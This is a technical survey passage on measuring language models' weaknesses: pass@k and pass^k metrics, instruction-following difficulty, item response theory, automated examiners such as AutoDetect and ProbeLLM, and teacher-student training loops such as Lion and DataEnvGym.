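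*Humanity's First Exam* used a filter that easy questions could pass by chance. To qualify, an original question had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts. If all five models answered a question correctly 98% of the time, it would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing a failure somewhere in those 20 attempts. Kelly and colleagues ran six new attempts per question for the published results, and 16 of the 18 models they evaluated came out after they had finished collecting questions. The scores therefore don't depend on the failures that qualified the questions. But the questions were still chosen to expose models' blind spots, so everyday questions would probably give higher scores.

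### Solving it once and solving it every time

A developer may want to know how often a student succeeds, whether it can succeed at all, or whether it succeeds every time. Kelly and colleagues calculate all of these from the same six attempts. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of correct attempts. Pass@4 is the probability that at least one of four attempts, drawn at random from the six, is correct. Pass^4 is the probability that all four are. If *c* of the six attempts are correct, and C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, then:

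pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

A model that gets five of six attempts right has a pass@1 of 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include at least one correct one. Its pass^4 is only 33%, because just five of the fifteen possible sets of four are all correct.

The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original and three variants, which change names, order or visual details but keep the task the same. In the strictest measure, a model must answer each of the four questions in a family correctly in all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts but averaged 86% on this measure. The differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when the models had to be right every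 time.

A fall from 97% to 86% is smaller than chance alone would produce, because a model with the same 97% chance of success on every attempt would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The failures must therefore be concentrated on certain questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed six times out of six, and the other half from questions where its results varied. Someone looking for a student's weaknesses needs repeated attempts at each question to tell these two kinds of question apart, because an average score combines them.

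Failing one question was also a weak sign that a model would fail its variants. Gemini 4 Carbon answered all four questions correctly in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures had been independent. Each of the 12 best models failed only one question in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed any. A single failed question is therefore not enough to show that the student lacks a skill, and the developer has to test several versions of the question.

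But different models often failed the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three questions in the family produced only 11 wrong answers together. Something about that variant was hard for models in general, although a manual check had found that its task was the same and its answer was clear.

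### How much the instruction helps

Repeated attempts take a lot of compute, and many instructions have no answer that a program could check. In *From Quantity to Quality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a score that requires neither attempts nor a judge. Given an instruction *Q* and an existing response *A*, usually the teacher's, the score compares how well the student predicts the tokens of *A* with and without *Q* in its context.

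The measure of prediction is the penalty from instruction tuning, −log *p* for each token, averaged over the response. If *L*(*A*|*Q*) is the average penalty with the instruction and *L*(*A*) the average without it, the instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, is:

IFD = *L*(*A*|*Q*) / *L*(*A*)

If the student gives a one-token response a probability of 0.2 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the penalty falls from 1.61 to 0.11 and the ratio is 0.07. The example counts as easy because the instruction makes the response easy to predict. If the instruction raises the probability only to 0.25, the penalty is 1.39 and the ratio is 0.86, so the example counts as hard. Dividing by *L*(*A*) is meant to correct for responses that are difficult to predict in any context, for example because they contain rare words.

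A ratio above 1 means that the instruction made the response less predictable. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are mismatched and discard the example. That is sensible when they are mismatched, but it can also remove examples that could correct a student's firm misconceptions. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "no". The student gives "no" a probability of 0.5 without the question, but only 0.1 with it, because the student is confidently wrong. The ratio is 2.30/0.69, or 3.3, so the filter discards an example that the student might have needed.

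The calculation requires two passes over an existing text, which takes much less computation than generating eight new responses. It also requires the student's token probabilities, which a developer training the student will have. In the main experiments, Li and colleagues first trained the student briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it some ability to follow instructions. They skipped this step with the later LLaMA2 models and still got good results.

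They then trained LLaMA 7B on the 5% of Alpaca's examples with the highest ratios, about 2,600 examples. In 100 comparisons, human raters preferred this student 49 times and the original Alpaca 26 times, with 25 ties. Students trained on the examples with the lowest ratios did worst of all the variants. Selecting by *L*(*A*|*Q*) alone also gave poor results, which suggests that the division matters. The high-ratio student's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 42.7% to 53.9%, but its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 41.7% to 36.5%.

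It is less clear what the ratio measures than its name suggests. The most common tasks among the top 5% of examples were writing and generating stories, while those among the bottom 5% were rewriting and editing sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that high ratios identify instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that many different stories would satisfy the same request, so the instruction does little to help the student predict the particular one in the data. An edited sentence is easier to predict because it mostly repeats words from the instruction. A student may therefore get a high ratio on story requests even if it writes good stories.

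It is also unclear how much the ratio depends on the student. Li and colleagues cite a follow-up study, *Superfiltering* (2024), which found that weak models' ratios were consistent with those of strong ones. This means a small model can filter data for a large one, but it also suggests that much of the ratio reflects the example itself. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared IFD with several other ways of selecting data. The benefits did not extend to IFEval, a test of how exactly models follow instructions, where training on the full data worked better.

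### Placing students and questions on one scale

The measures so far describe one question and one student at a time. Item response theory, which test designers developed for human examinations, uses the results of many test takers on many questions. It assigns every test taker an ability and every question a difficulty on the same scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version to language models. The probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly is:

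*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*P* follows an S-shaped logistic curve as ability increases. The question's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of success, and its discrimination, *a*, determines how steep the curve is (*FoundationalASSIST*, 2026).

For a question with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, a student with an ability of 0 succeeds 18% of the time and one with an ability of 2 succeeds 82% of the time. With a discrimination of only 0.3, the figures would be 43% and 57%, and the question would hardly distinguish between the two. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong reference answers. (The simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. Li, Chen and colleagues used it to calculate how hard their examination questions were for the 21 models,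 and the result matched human difficulty about as poorly as the models' own estimates had.)

The curve also shows which questions are most informative about a given student. The information a question provides about ability is *a*² × *P*(1 − *P*). Some training methods also use *P*(1 − *P*) to score questions, and it is highest when the student succeeds half the time. A question that a student solves 98% of the time provides only 8% as much information as an equally discriminating one at 50%.

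Hofmann and colleagues used this to build an adaptive test. They first fitted the curves to published results from 102 models. The program then estimates the student's ability, picks the question that provides the most information at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. With ten questions per benchmark, its predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for another way of choosing ten questions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) needed only 41 of the 5,600 questions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to come close to the ability estimate from the full set.

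A single ability score can hide the weaknesses a developer is looking for. The student in the temperature example might have a high ability score in school mathematics and still fail most questions about temperature differences. Hofmann and colleagues tried giving each model several ability scores, but this gave worse results. A developer could instead look for questions on which the student does much worse than its overall ability predicts. Several such questions on the same topic would suggest a gap specific to this student.

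New questions are a bigger problem, because the theory can place a question on the scale only after a range of models have attempted it, and a question that a teacher has just written has no results. Developers also have far fewer models to test than examination boards have candidates. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples.

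The paper's remedy, which applies to multiple-choice questions, is to score a model by the probability it gave to the correct option instead of only by whether it was right. A model that gives the correct option 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55 scores 0.45, where ordinary marking would give it zero. This gets more information from each model. For models that return only text, the method uses right and wrong answers and places them on the same scale.

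## Examining one model to find its weaknesses

An adaptive test like the one by Hofmann and colleagues picks each question from a fixed set. A teacher model can instead write each new question based on the student's last answer, so it can follow up on a weakness that no existing test covers.

### Follow-up questions and peer examination

*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to interview eight other models. GPT-4 wrote 10,000 questions, ten on each of 1,000 subjects, and marked the answers. It then wrote follow-up questions about a sample of the answers that had received full marks. For example, Flan-T5, a Google model, had correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices, so GPT-4 asked it for the advantages of silicon. Flan-T5 replied that silicon is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element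 on Earth. This reply was false and did not answer the question.

Most of the models did worse in the second round. LLaMA-65B, with five worked examples in its prompt, got full marks on 62.9% of the first-round questions and 53.2% of the follow-ups. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' knowledge was shallower than their first answers suggested. But the follow-ups may have been a different kind of question, since naming a material takes recall and explaining its advantages takes analysis. In the first round, LLaMA-65B got full marks on 88.2% of the recall questions and 48.1% of the analysis questions, so a larger share of analysis questions could explain the whole drop. ChatGPT got full marks on 99.3% of the first-round questions and all the follow-ups, so the interview revealed almost no weaknesses in it. The researchers stopped after two rounds because of the cost.

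A single examiner also knows some subjects better than others. Bai and colleagues therefore had four models (Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna) examine one another. Each model wrote 100 questions and marked the other three models' answers. The other three got full marks on only 41% or 42% of Claude's questions. In the examinations set by ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna, every model got full marks on at least 92%. Claude did not take its own examination, so it averaged 98% while the others averaged below 80%. After the researchers rescaled each examination so that the best result was 100, all four averages were between 97 and 100. Because Claude both wrote and marked its questions, the results don't show whether the questions were harder or the marking was stricter.

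### Eight patterns in GPT-4's errors

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, looked for what a model's errors had in common, whereas a follow-up question explores one answer at a time. Their method, Self-Challenge, began with 189 questions from websites and earlier studies that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They gave GPT-4 each question with its wrong answer and the correct one, and asked it to explain how the question had led to the error. GPT-4 then summarised its explanations as 14 patterns, each with advice on writing more questions of that kind.

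To test a pattern, GPT-4 used it to write ten new questions in each of four subject areas, and then answered them. People told GPT-4 which of the 40 questions it had got wrong, and it revised the pattern. For example, the revised version of a pattern about sentences with many clauses specified which grammatical relationships to ask about, gave two examples, and advised against questions that only test facts. After two rounds, the researchers had discarded the patterns whose questions GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, leaving eight.

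GPT-4 then wrote ten questions for each combination of the eight patterns and 30 Wikipedia titles, or 2,400 in total. The researchers removed 565 that had strayed from the pattern or had no definite answer. People wrote reference answers for the other 1,835, with some help from GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 45% of these questions correctly, but its results varied greatly between patterns:

| Pattern | Correct answers by GPT-4 |
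|---|---|
| Logical reasoning and paradoxes | 68% |
| Questions that assume something exists | 68% |
| Bias towards well-known information | 66% |
| Complex sentence structure | 57% |
| Recursive and unusual patterns | 42% |
| Confusion about times and events | 38% |
| Complex counting or identification | 22% |
| Manipulating text | 9% |

One counting question is how many words in a sentence about the baseball player Joey Votto have "e" as their third letter and end in "n". The correct answer is zero. Chen and colleagues attribute failures on such questions to models reading text as tokens rather than letter by letter.

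The patterns were also difficult for other models. Under the same automatic marking, GPT-4 scored 48% on the questions and all twelve other models scored lower, including GPT-4o with 32% and Claude 3 Sonnet with 24%. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had helped with the reference answers and was also the judge, but the results suggest that Self-Challenge mostly found difficulties that language models shared at the time.

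Training on the questions did little to remove these difficulties. Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 500 questions, and its score on 1,000 others rose from 7.4% to 10.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that assume something exists, where the score rose from 8% to 31%. On text manipulation, the score fell from 1% to zero.

### AutoDetect's search for low scores

Self-Challenge needs a collection of known failures to start from. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AUTODETECT*, started with only a short description of a task, such as writing Python functions. GPT-4 plays three roles in their method, which they call the Examiner, the Questioner and the Assessor:

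1. The Examiner divides the task into categories and lists up to six "knowledge points" in each.
2. The Questioner writes five seed questions on a knowledge point, and the target model answers them. GPT-4 supplies reference answers and scores the target's responses from 1 to 10.
3. The Questioner receives earlier questions with their scores, ranked so that it can build on the ones with low scores. It writes a new question that should score below 3. The target answers, and the question and its score join the history. This happens ten times for each knowledge point.
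4. The Assessor reads the responses with low scores and proposes a weak point that the list does not include yet. If the Examiner finds it relevant and different enough from the others, the Questioner starts a new search there.

Suppose the student from the temperature example is the target, and one knowledge point is converting units. Four of the seed questions are about lengths and weights, and the student gets them right. The fifth involves a fall in temperature, and the student's answer gets a low score, so the Questioner writes more questions like it. The Assessor could then propose temperature differences as a separate knowledge point, and the student would answer another 15 questions about them.

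The Assessor proposed different additions for different models. For example, in a category about simulating scenarios, it added business, humorous and financial scenarios for Llama2-7b-Chat, but historical, poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method finds weaknesses specific to each model. But some of the difference could be due to chance, because repeated runs on the same model also found different problems.

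A response counts as a failure if its score is 3 or lower. The researchers examined ten models on following instructions, high-school mathematics and Python programming. These are the failure rates for six of them:

| Target model | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 43.3% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama2-70b-Chat | 37.3% | 76.9% | 59.8% | 58.0% |
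| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 27.6% | 60.9% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Claude-3-sonnet | 19.2% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama3-70b-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.7% | 15.7% | 21.5% |

The search also found weaknesses that ordinary tests had missed. Some models that could solve over 90% of the word problems in GSM8K made mistakes in simple calculations with angles.

### Why 69% is not an error rate

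AutoDetect writes separate questions for each target model and bases most of them on earlier questions with low scores. The 69% figure for Llama2-7b-Chat is therefore not the share of questions the model gets wrong in normal use. It also differs from an ordinary error rate, which estimates how often a model fails on questions from a fixed collection.

The temperature example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the student fails 75% of questions about temperature differences and 5% of other measurement questions, and that one measurement question in 50 is about temperature differences. Its ordinary error rate is then 6.4%. If an examiner asks five ordinary measurement questions, discovers the weakness and then asks ten questions about temperature differences, the expected failure rate over all 15 is about 52%.

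The failure rate therefore depends on how the examiner searches. Cheng and colleagues tested how well Llama2-7b-Chat follows instructions. It failed 20.4% of questions written with *Self-Instruct*, which doesn't search for failures, and 56.8% of those written with AutoDetect's search. (The 43.3% in the table is lower, presumably because it includes the seed questions.) The failure rate was even higher with two other search methods, PAIR (62.3%), which researchers had developed to get around models' safety training, and OPRO (72.9%), a general method in which a model keeps improving on its earlier attempts. But both kept returning to the same few weaknesses. An examiner could reach 100% by repeating one question that the target always fails, but this would reveal very little.

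The failure rates can still be useful for comparing models examined by the same procedure. Cheng and colleagues' ranking of the ten models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. A stronger model presumably has fewer weaknesses for the search to find. Such a high correlation is also easier to reach when the models differ as much as these did. Repeating the examination of Llama2-7b-Chat changed its failure rates by up to 4.4 percentage points, so the method can't distinguish Mistral Large at 26.8% from GLM-4-Air at 26.7%.

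Some of the failures are the examiner's mistakes. People who audited a sample found that about one in eight reference answers was wrong. One question in the paper requires a function that turns a Python set into a list in the original order, but a Python set has no fixed order.

### ProbeLLM's tree search

AutoDetect runs ten search steps on every knowledge point, even if the first few find nothing. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results so far to decide where the next question should go. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs for deciding which of many branches to explore when time is limited.

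The search starts from questions that the target has failed in an existing benchmark. Each question starts a branch in two trees, one for broad exploration and one for local. In the broad tree, a program groups the questions asked so far by topic and picks a typical one from each group. The teacher, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, reads these and writes a question on a different topic. In the local tree, the teacher makes a small change to one question, such as replacing a name or an attribute.

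For every question in a tree, the program records how many times the search has passed through it, *N*, and how many of those visits produced a failure, *E*. To place a new question, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score, until it reaches a question that has room for another child. The score of a child is:

score = *E*/*N* + *β* × √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*)

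Here *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the parent. The first term is the child's failure rate so far. The second term is larger for children the search has rarely visited, and *β* sets the weight of this term. The program uses the same formula to choose between the broad tree and the local one.

Suppose the search has visited a parent question 20 times. Child A has produced 9 failures in 15 visits and child B has produced 2 in 5:

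| Child | Failure rate | √(ln 20 / *N*) | Score with *β* = 0.5 | Score with *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.17 |

With a weight of 0.5, the program picks A, which has the higher failure rate. With a weight of 1, it picks B, because five visits to B are too few to rule out that it is the better branch. If the target fails the next question under B, B's score rises to 1.21 and the program picks B again. If the target answers correctly, B's score falls to 1.046, just below A's new score of 1.051, and the program returns to A.

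The formula counts every failure equally, whether it is a new kind or a repeat. Huang and colleagues say they aim to find many distinct failure modes with several examples of each, but only the teacher's instructions in the broad tree push the search towards new topics.

The teacher can run Python programs and search the web, both to write a question and to find its answer. For a question about arithmetic with 32-bit numbers, for example, it can compute the reference answer with a program instead of working it out in text. If the program crashes, the teacher gets the error message and can try again up to three times before the question is dropped. GPT-5.2 compares the target's response with the reference answer.

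Five people checked a sample of the questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The remaining errors matter more when the target is strong. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36 of the 100 questions derived from the knowledge test MMLU. If about six of the 100 reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to a sixth of its failures.

### From failure cases to failure modes

After a few hundred questions, the developer still has to work out what the model's many failures have in common. AutoDetect groups them by knowledge point, which mostly means by topic. Huang and colleagues try to group them by how the model went wrong.

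For each failure, GPT-5.2 writes a short description of the error. Another model converts the question and this description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering program then finds dense groups of embeddings and leaves out isolated failures. Without the error descriptions, the program would mostly group the questions by subject, so two questions about temperature would end up together even if the student had misread one and miscalculated the other.

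A language model then describes what the failures in each group have in common. It receives three failures from the centre of the group and some from the edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the target answered correctly, to show where the weakness stops.

In the temperature example, the central failures might involve a drop of 9 °C outdoors, in an oven and in a greenhouse. A model that saw only these could conclude that the student is bad at converting temperatures. Suppose the nearest success asks for a reading of 9 °C in Fahrenheit, and the student correctly answers 48.2 °F. Comparing this with the failures shows that the student can convert readings but not differences. A teacher could write new questions from that description, while "bad at converting temperatures" would mostly lead to questions the student can already answer.

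One failure mode in the paper involves database design. When asked to design a database for a public library, the target created a separate table for authors but also put an author column in the table of books, so each name would be stored twice and someone correcting one copy might forget the other. The description of this failure mode suggests that the target was copying common templates without checking them against the rules of database design. That may be right, but it is a guess, because the method uses only the questions given to the target and its answers.

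To check the groups, Huang and colleagues showed people five failures, four from one group and one from another, and people picked the odd one out 93.3% of the time. This does not prove that the other four failures had the same cause, because people may have spotted the odd one out by its subject. People also rated the descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 on average for being faithful, specific and useful.

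The groups also depend on the settings of the clustering program. Huang and colleagues varied these settings and found that pairs of failures grouped together at least once were together under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the target. They consider this stable, but at the lower end many failures would move to a different group, or to none, if the developer changed a setting.

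### Results for twelve models

Huang and colleagues examined twelve models with 100 questions for each of five starting benchmarks. Failure rates ranged from 31% to 90%. Averaged over the five benchmarks, GPT-oss-20b had the lowest rate, 37%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the highest, 80%. Each question cost at most about 10 cents, so a full examination of one model cost less than $50.

Models with higher failure rates also had more groups of failures, with a correlation of 0.86. The paper interprets this to mean that these models have more varied weaknesses. That is plausible, but a clustering program usually finds more groups when it is given more failures. Many failures did not belong to any group, including half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

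ProbeLLM's search found failures that the original benchmarks had not. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on the benchmarks formed 4 groups averaging 30 failures each, while the failures ProbeLLM found formed 10 groups averaging 11. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered them again, only a few groups contained failures from both.

They also compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect and PAIR, using GPT-5.2 to write the questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target:

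| Method | Failure rate, by benchmark | Failures outside any group |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 71% to 90% | 37% |
| AutoDetect | 38% to 67% | 61% |
| PAIR | 35% to 46% | 77% |

A method can raise its failure rate by repeating itself, which is also a problem with AutoDetect's own figures. The last column is more informative, and shows that ProbeLLM's failures were easier to organise into patterns. But Huang and colleagues built their own versions of the other two methods. Their AutoDetect started from benchmark questions instead of the Examiner's list of knowledge points, and ran for at most three rounds. The original, which took ten search steps per knowledge point, might have done better.

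Another experiment suggests that a higher failure rate can even be a sign of a worse examiner. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama-3.3-70B, a much weaker model. Llama may have found more weaknesses, but it may also have written more faulty questions or wrong reference answers.

### Keeping the questions realistic

A sound question can expose a real weakness even if hardly any user would ask it. This matters more for a company that wants to know where its product will fail its customers than for a general examination. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for failures using questions that real shoppers might ask a shopping assistant built on Qwen3-8B. The assistant answered questions about 100 vacuum cleaners, sofas, televisions and packs of nappies.

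PQR alternates between rewriting the questions and rewriting the prompt that generates them. To vary a question, a model adds spelling mistakes, changes words or sentences, or adopts a different persona, tone or scenario. A judge scores the assistant's answers for helpfulness, and PQR keeps the questions and kinds of change that led to the least helpful answers.

A model then reviews the results and explains why some questions sound unnatural and what made the assistant fail or succeed. It uses this feedback to write three new prompts. One reuses what has worked, one tries approaches unlike those the assistant handled well, and one targets the kinds of unhelpfulness that have come up least often.

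In one of the paper's examples, the first prompt produced a question about the number of audio inputs on a television. After a revision that favoured short questions about several features, the question became "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?" Further changes made it "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant replied that the television had two audio inputs and ignored the connector. This failure to answer both parts is probably a more useful finding than the spelling mistakes, which make the question look hastily typed.

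Lu and colleagues compared PQR with two methods that mainly improve the prompt, GEPA and ACE, and two that mainly rewrite individual questions, TAP and PAIR. Three language models rated the questions' realism from 1 to 5. The variety score, based on embeddings, is higher when the questions are less similar to one another.

| Source of questions | Unhelpful answers | Realism | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
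| PQR | 56.3% | 3.66 | 0.55 |
| GEPA | 45.6% | 3.81 | 0.36 |
| ACE | 39.6% | 2.66 | 0.43 |
| TAP | 33.4% | 2.31 | 0.56 |
| PAIR | 31.6% | 1.83 | 0.58 |
| Real shoppers | not given | 4.51 | 0.53 |

GEPA's questions sounded natural but were repetitive, while TAP and PAIR wrote varied questions that sounded artificial. PQR's questions were nearly as varied as those of real shoppers and nearly as realistic as GEPA's. Human raters scored PQR slightly higher than GEPA, at 2.50 against 2.24 on a three-point scale, and gave the real questions 2.69. In a separate experiment on unsafe answers, PQR found the most realistic failures, though not the largest number.

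The judge's helpfulness scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75, although the researchers checked only 30 answers. The comparison also leaves out how often the assistant was unhelpful to the real shoppers. Without that figure, a company can use PQR's questions to see how its assistant fails, but not to estimate how many customers will get an unhelpful answer.

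## Turning a student's failures into new training data

An examination like ProbeLLM's gives the developer a list of questions the student got wrong. The teacher can then write more tasks of the same kind for the student to train on. After training, the developer examines the student again, and the teacher uses the new failures to write the next batch. The developer doesn't have to train the teacher for this closed loop, because putting information about the student into the teacher's prompt is enough.

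### The general loop

Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built *DataEnvGym*, a software framework for comparing different versions of this loop. In each round, a program tests the student and reports the results, the teacher uses the report to plan new examples, a generator produces them, and a training program updates the student.

The framework has three versions. In the simplest, the report is a list of the student's answers with their marks. In the second, a language model first sorts the questions by skill, such as algebra, so the teacher can see which skills are weak. In the third, the teacher only chooses, for each skill, whether to add new subskills or change how many examples the existing ones get.

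To find out whether the feedback matters, Khan and colleagues ran the same loop with random training examples in the teacher's prompt in place of the student's errors. GPT-4o was the teacher. These are the results for the simplest version, in percent:

| Student | Test | Before training | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | Questions about images | 44.2 | 43.5 | 47.9 |
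| Gemma 2 2B | Competition mathematics | 15.8 | 19.8 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Programming | 16.5 | 16.5 | 18.9 |

The average gain was 4.6 percentage points with feedback and 1.1 without. Since the teacher saw typical questions in both cases, the difference must come from seeing which ones the student failed. The advantage was smaller in the third version, where the gains were 3.3 and 2.2 points.

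Khan and colleagues broke down the mathematics results by skill and found that the student improved most on skills of medium difficulty. It gained almost nothing in calculus and optimisation, which were hard, and got worse at trigonometry, which was easy. The student may already have been near its limit on the easy skills. The hard questions may have been too difficult for it, or GPT-4o may have been worse at writing them.

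### Lion's three stages

To train *Lion* in 2023, Jiang and colleagues used separate prompts to have ChatGPT respond to instructions, judge responses and write new instructions. The student was LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

The method uses two collections of instructions, the train pool and the cache pool. Both start out as Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. Each round then has three stages:

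1. *Imitation:* ChatGPT responds to every instruction in the train pool, and the student trains on these responses.
2. *Discrimination:* both models respond to every instruction in the cache pool, and ChatGPT scores the responses. An instruction counts as hard if the gap between the two scores is at least 1.0. All others count as easy.
3. *Generation:* ChatGPT writes 6,000 new instructions. Half are modelled on hard ones and have the same domain and type of task. The other half are modelled on easy ones and have the same domain but should be "even more rare". A program rejects any instruction whose wording is too close to an existing one.

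The new instructions replace everything in the train pool, so the student trains only on new material in later rounds. They are also added to the cache pool, which grows from 52,000 instructions to 58,000 and then 64,000. The examination therefore includes the old instructions and can detect anything the student has forgotten. Over three rounds, the method produces 18,000 new instructions, for a total of 70,000 with the originals.

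Suppose the student from the temperature example gets 5 points for its answer about the cooler evening and ChatGPT gets 9. The 4-point gap makes the instruction hard, and ChatGPT might write a new one about a greenhouse at 70 °F that warms by 5 °C. The student correctly converts 85 °F to Celsius, so that instruction counts as easy. ChatGPT might use it to write one about converting to the obsolete Réaumur scale.

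The loop relies on each new instruction being similar to one that was hard for the student, and doesn't test whether the new one is also hard before training on it.

Jiang and colleagues report about 450,000 calls to ChatGPT for each student, at a cost of nearly $900. Scoring the cache pool in three rounds, with two calls per instruction, takes 348,000 calls. Writing the responses takes another 70,000, and writing the new instructions takes 18,000. By this count, about four in five calls went to looking for the student's weaknesses.

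### The min-max game

Jiang and colleagues describe the loop as a game between two players. The student tries to make the gap between its responses and the teacher's as small as possible, while the other player looks for instructions that make the gap as large as possible:

min over students, max over sets of instructions: average gap score

They concentrate on hard instructions because these account for most of the overall gap between the student and the teacher. If 80% of instructions have a gap of 0.1 and 20% have a gap of 3, the average is 0.68, and the hard instructions contribute 0.60 of it. Hard instructions become easy as the student masters them, so the other player has to keep finding new ones. Ideally, the game ends when the judge can no longer tell the student's responses from the teacher's.

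This describes the aim better than the procedure. ChatGPT does not learn to find larger gaps, and the prompts ask for instructions about as difficult as the originals, half of which are easy. Lion is closer to repeated sampling around known weaknesses than to a search for the worst case. The game could also end too early, since a judge might miss remaining differences.

### Mixing hard and easy instructions

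Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold for classing an instruction as hard and the mix of hard and easy instructions, using the student with 7 billion parameters. They tested the student on 80 open-ended questions, AGIEval (a collection of examination questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The standard version uses a threshold of 1.0 and equal numbers of hard and easy instructions.

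| Version | Open-ended questions (% of ChatGPT's score) | AGIEval (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| Threshold 0 | 89.6 | 22.4 | 26.5 |
| Threshold 2.0 | 92.2 | 24.6 | 31.3 |
| Only hard instructions | 89.6 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| Two hard for each easy | 93.0 | 25.7 | 33.1 |
| Only easy instructions | 90.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

With a threshold of 0, an instruction counts as hard even if the student ties with the teacher, so the selection hardly targets weaknesses. A threshold of 2.0 leaves fewer hard instructions to build on, and scores were slightly lower, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the loss of variety. They included easy instructions to add variety and keep the student from forgetting what it could already do. A mix of hard and easy instructions worked best on all three tests, although scores on BIG-Bench Hard were highest with two hard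 instructions for each easy one.

However, the reasoning scores are weak evidence because they are close to chance. Both reasoning tests are multiple choice here, and random guessing would score about 30% on BIG-Bench Hard and 22.5% on AGIEval. A student that scores 24.3% on BIG-Bench Hard is below chance, probably because of the form of its answers. The marking program took the first capital letter of a response as the answer. Taken literally, this rule would make the program record "The answer is B" as T. Vicuna, the main competitor, scored only 1.2% on a set of logic questions with seven options, where guessing would score 14%. Training on hard instructions may have improved the students' reasoning, but it may also have made them more likely to begin with an option's letter.

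### How close Lion came to ChatGPT

The larger student, Lion-13B, achieved 98.4% of the score of its teacher, ChatGPT, on the 80 open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. This figure averages two scoring methods, and Lion-13B scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on one of them. On AGIEval, Lion-13B scored 34.2% and ChatGPT 47.2%. Lion-13B therefore reached 72% of ChatGPT's score, but its margin over random guessing was only 47% of ChatGPT's.

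GPT-4 scored responses on the open-ended questions, and it can give a high score to a fluent response in ChatGPT's style that contains little reasoning. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge an earlier criticism that models trained to imitate ChatGPT pick up its style but improve little on harder tasks. They also note that Lion still lagged behind ChatGPT in complex reasoning, though it did better than earlier imitation models.

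A later comparison by Yue and colleagues was less favourable to Lion-7B. It used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Lion-7B won 3.40% of these comparisons, WizardLM-7B 3.18% and ChatGPT 9.20%. On the 80 questions, Lion-7B had achieved 93.8% of ChatGPT's score. Both results can be right, because a small but consistent difference between models has little effect on the ratio of their average scores but a large effect on how often each wins. If a judge always gave one model 9 points and another 8.4, the second would have 93% of the first one's score but never win against it.

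Yue and colleagues list Lion among models based on LLaMA2, but the original Lion was trained from the first LLaMA, and they do not mention retraining it. If they tested the original Lion, some of their model's lead over it comes from a better starting model.

### TAPIR's planned curriculum

TAPIR, the method from that comparison, scores the student only once, to select the 11,000 hard Alpaca instructions. The rest of the training follows a fixed plan that changes the mix of tasks, the style of the responses and the share of hard instructions in each round.

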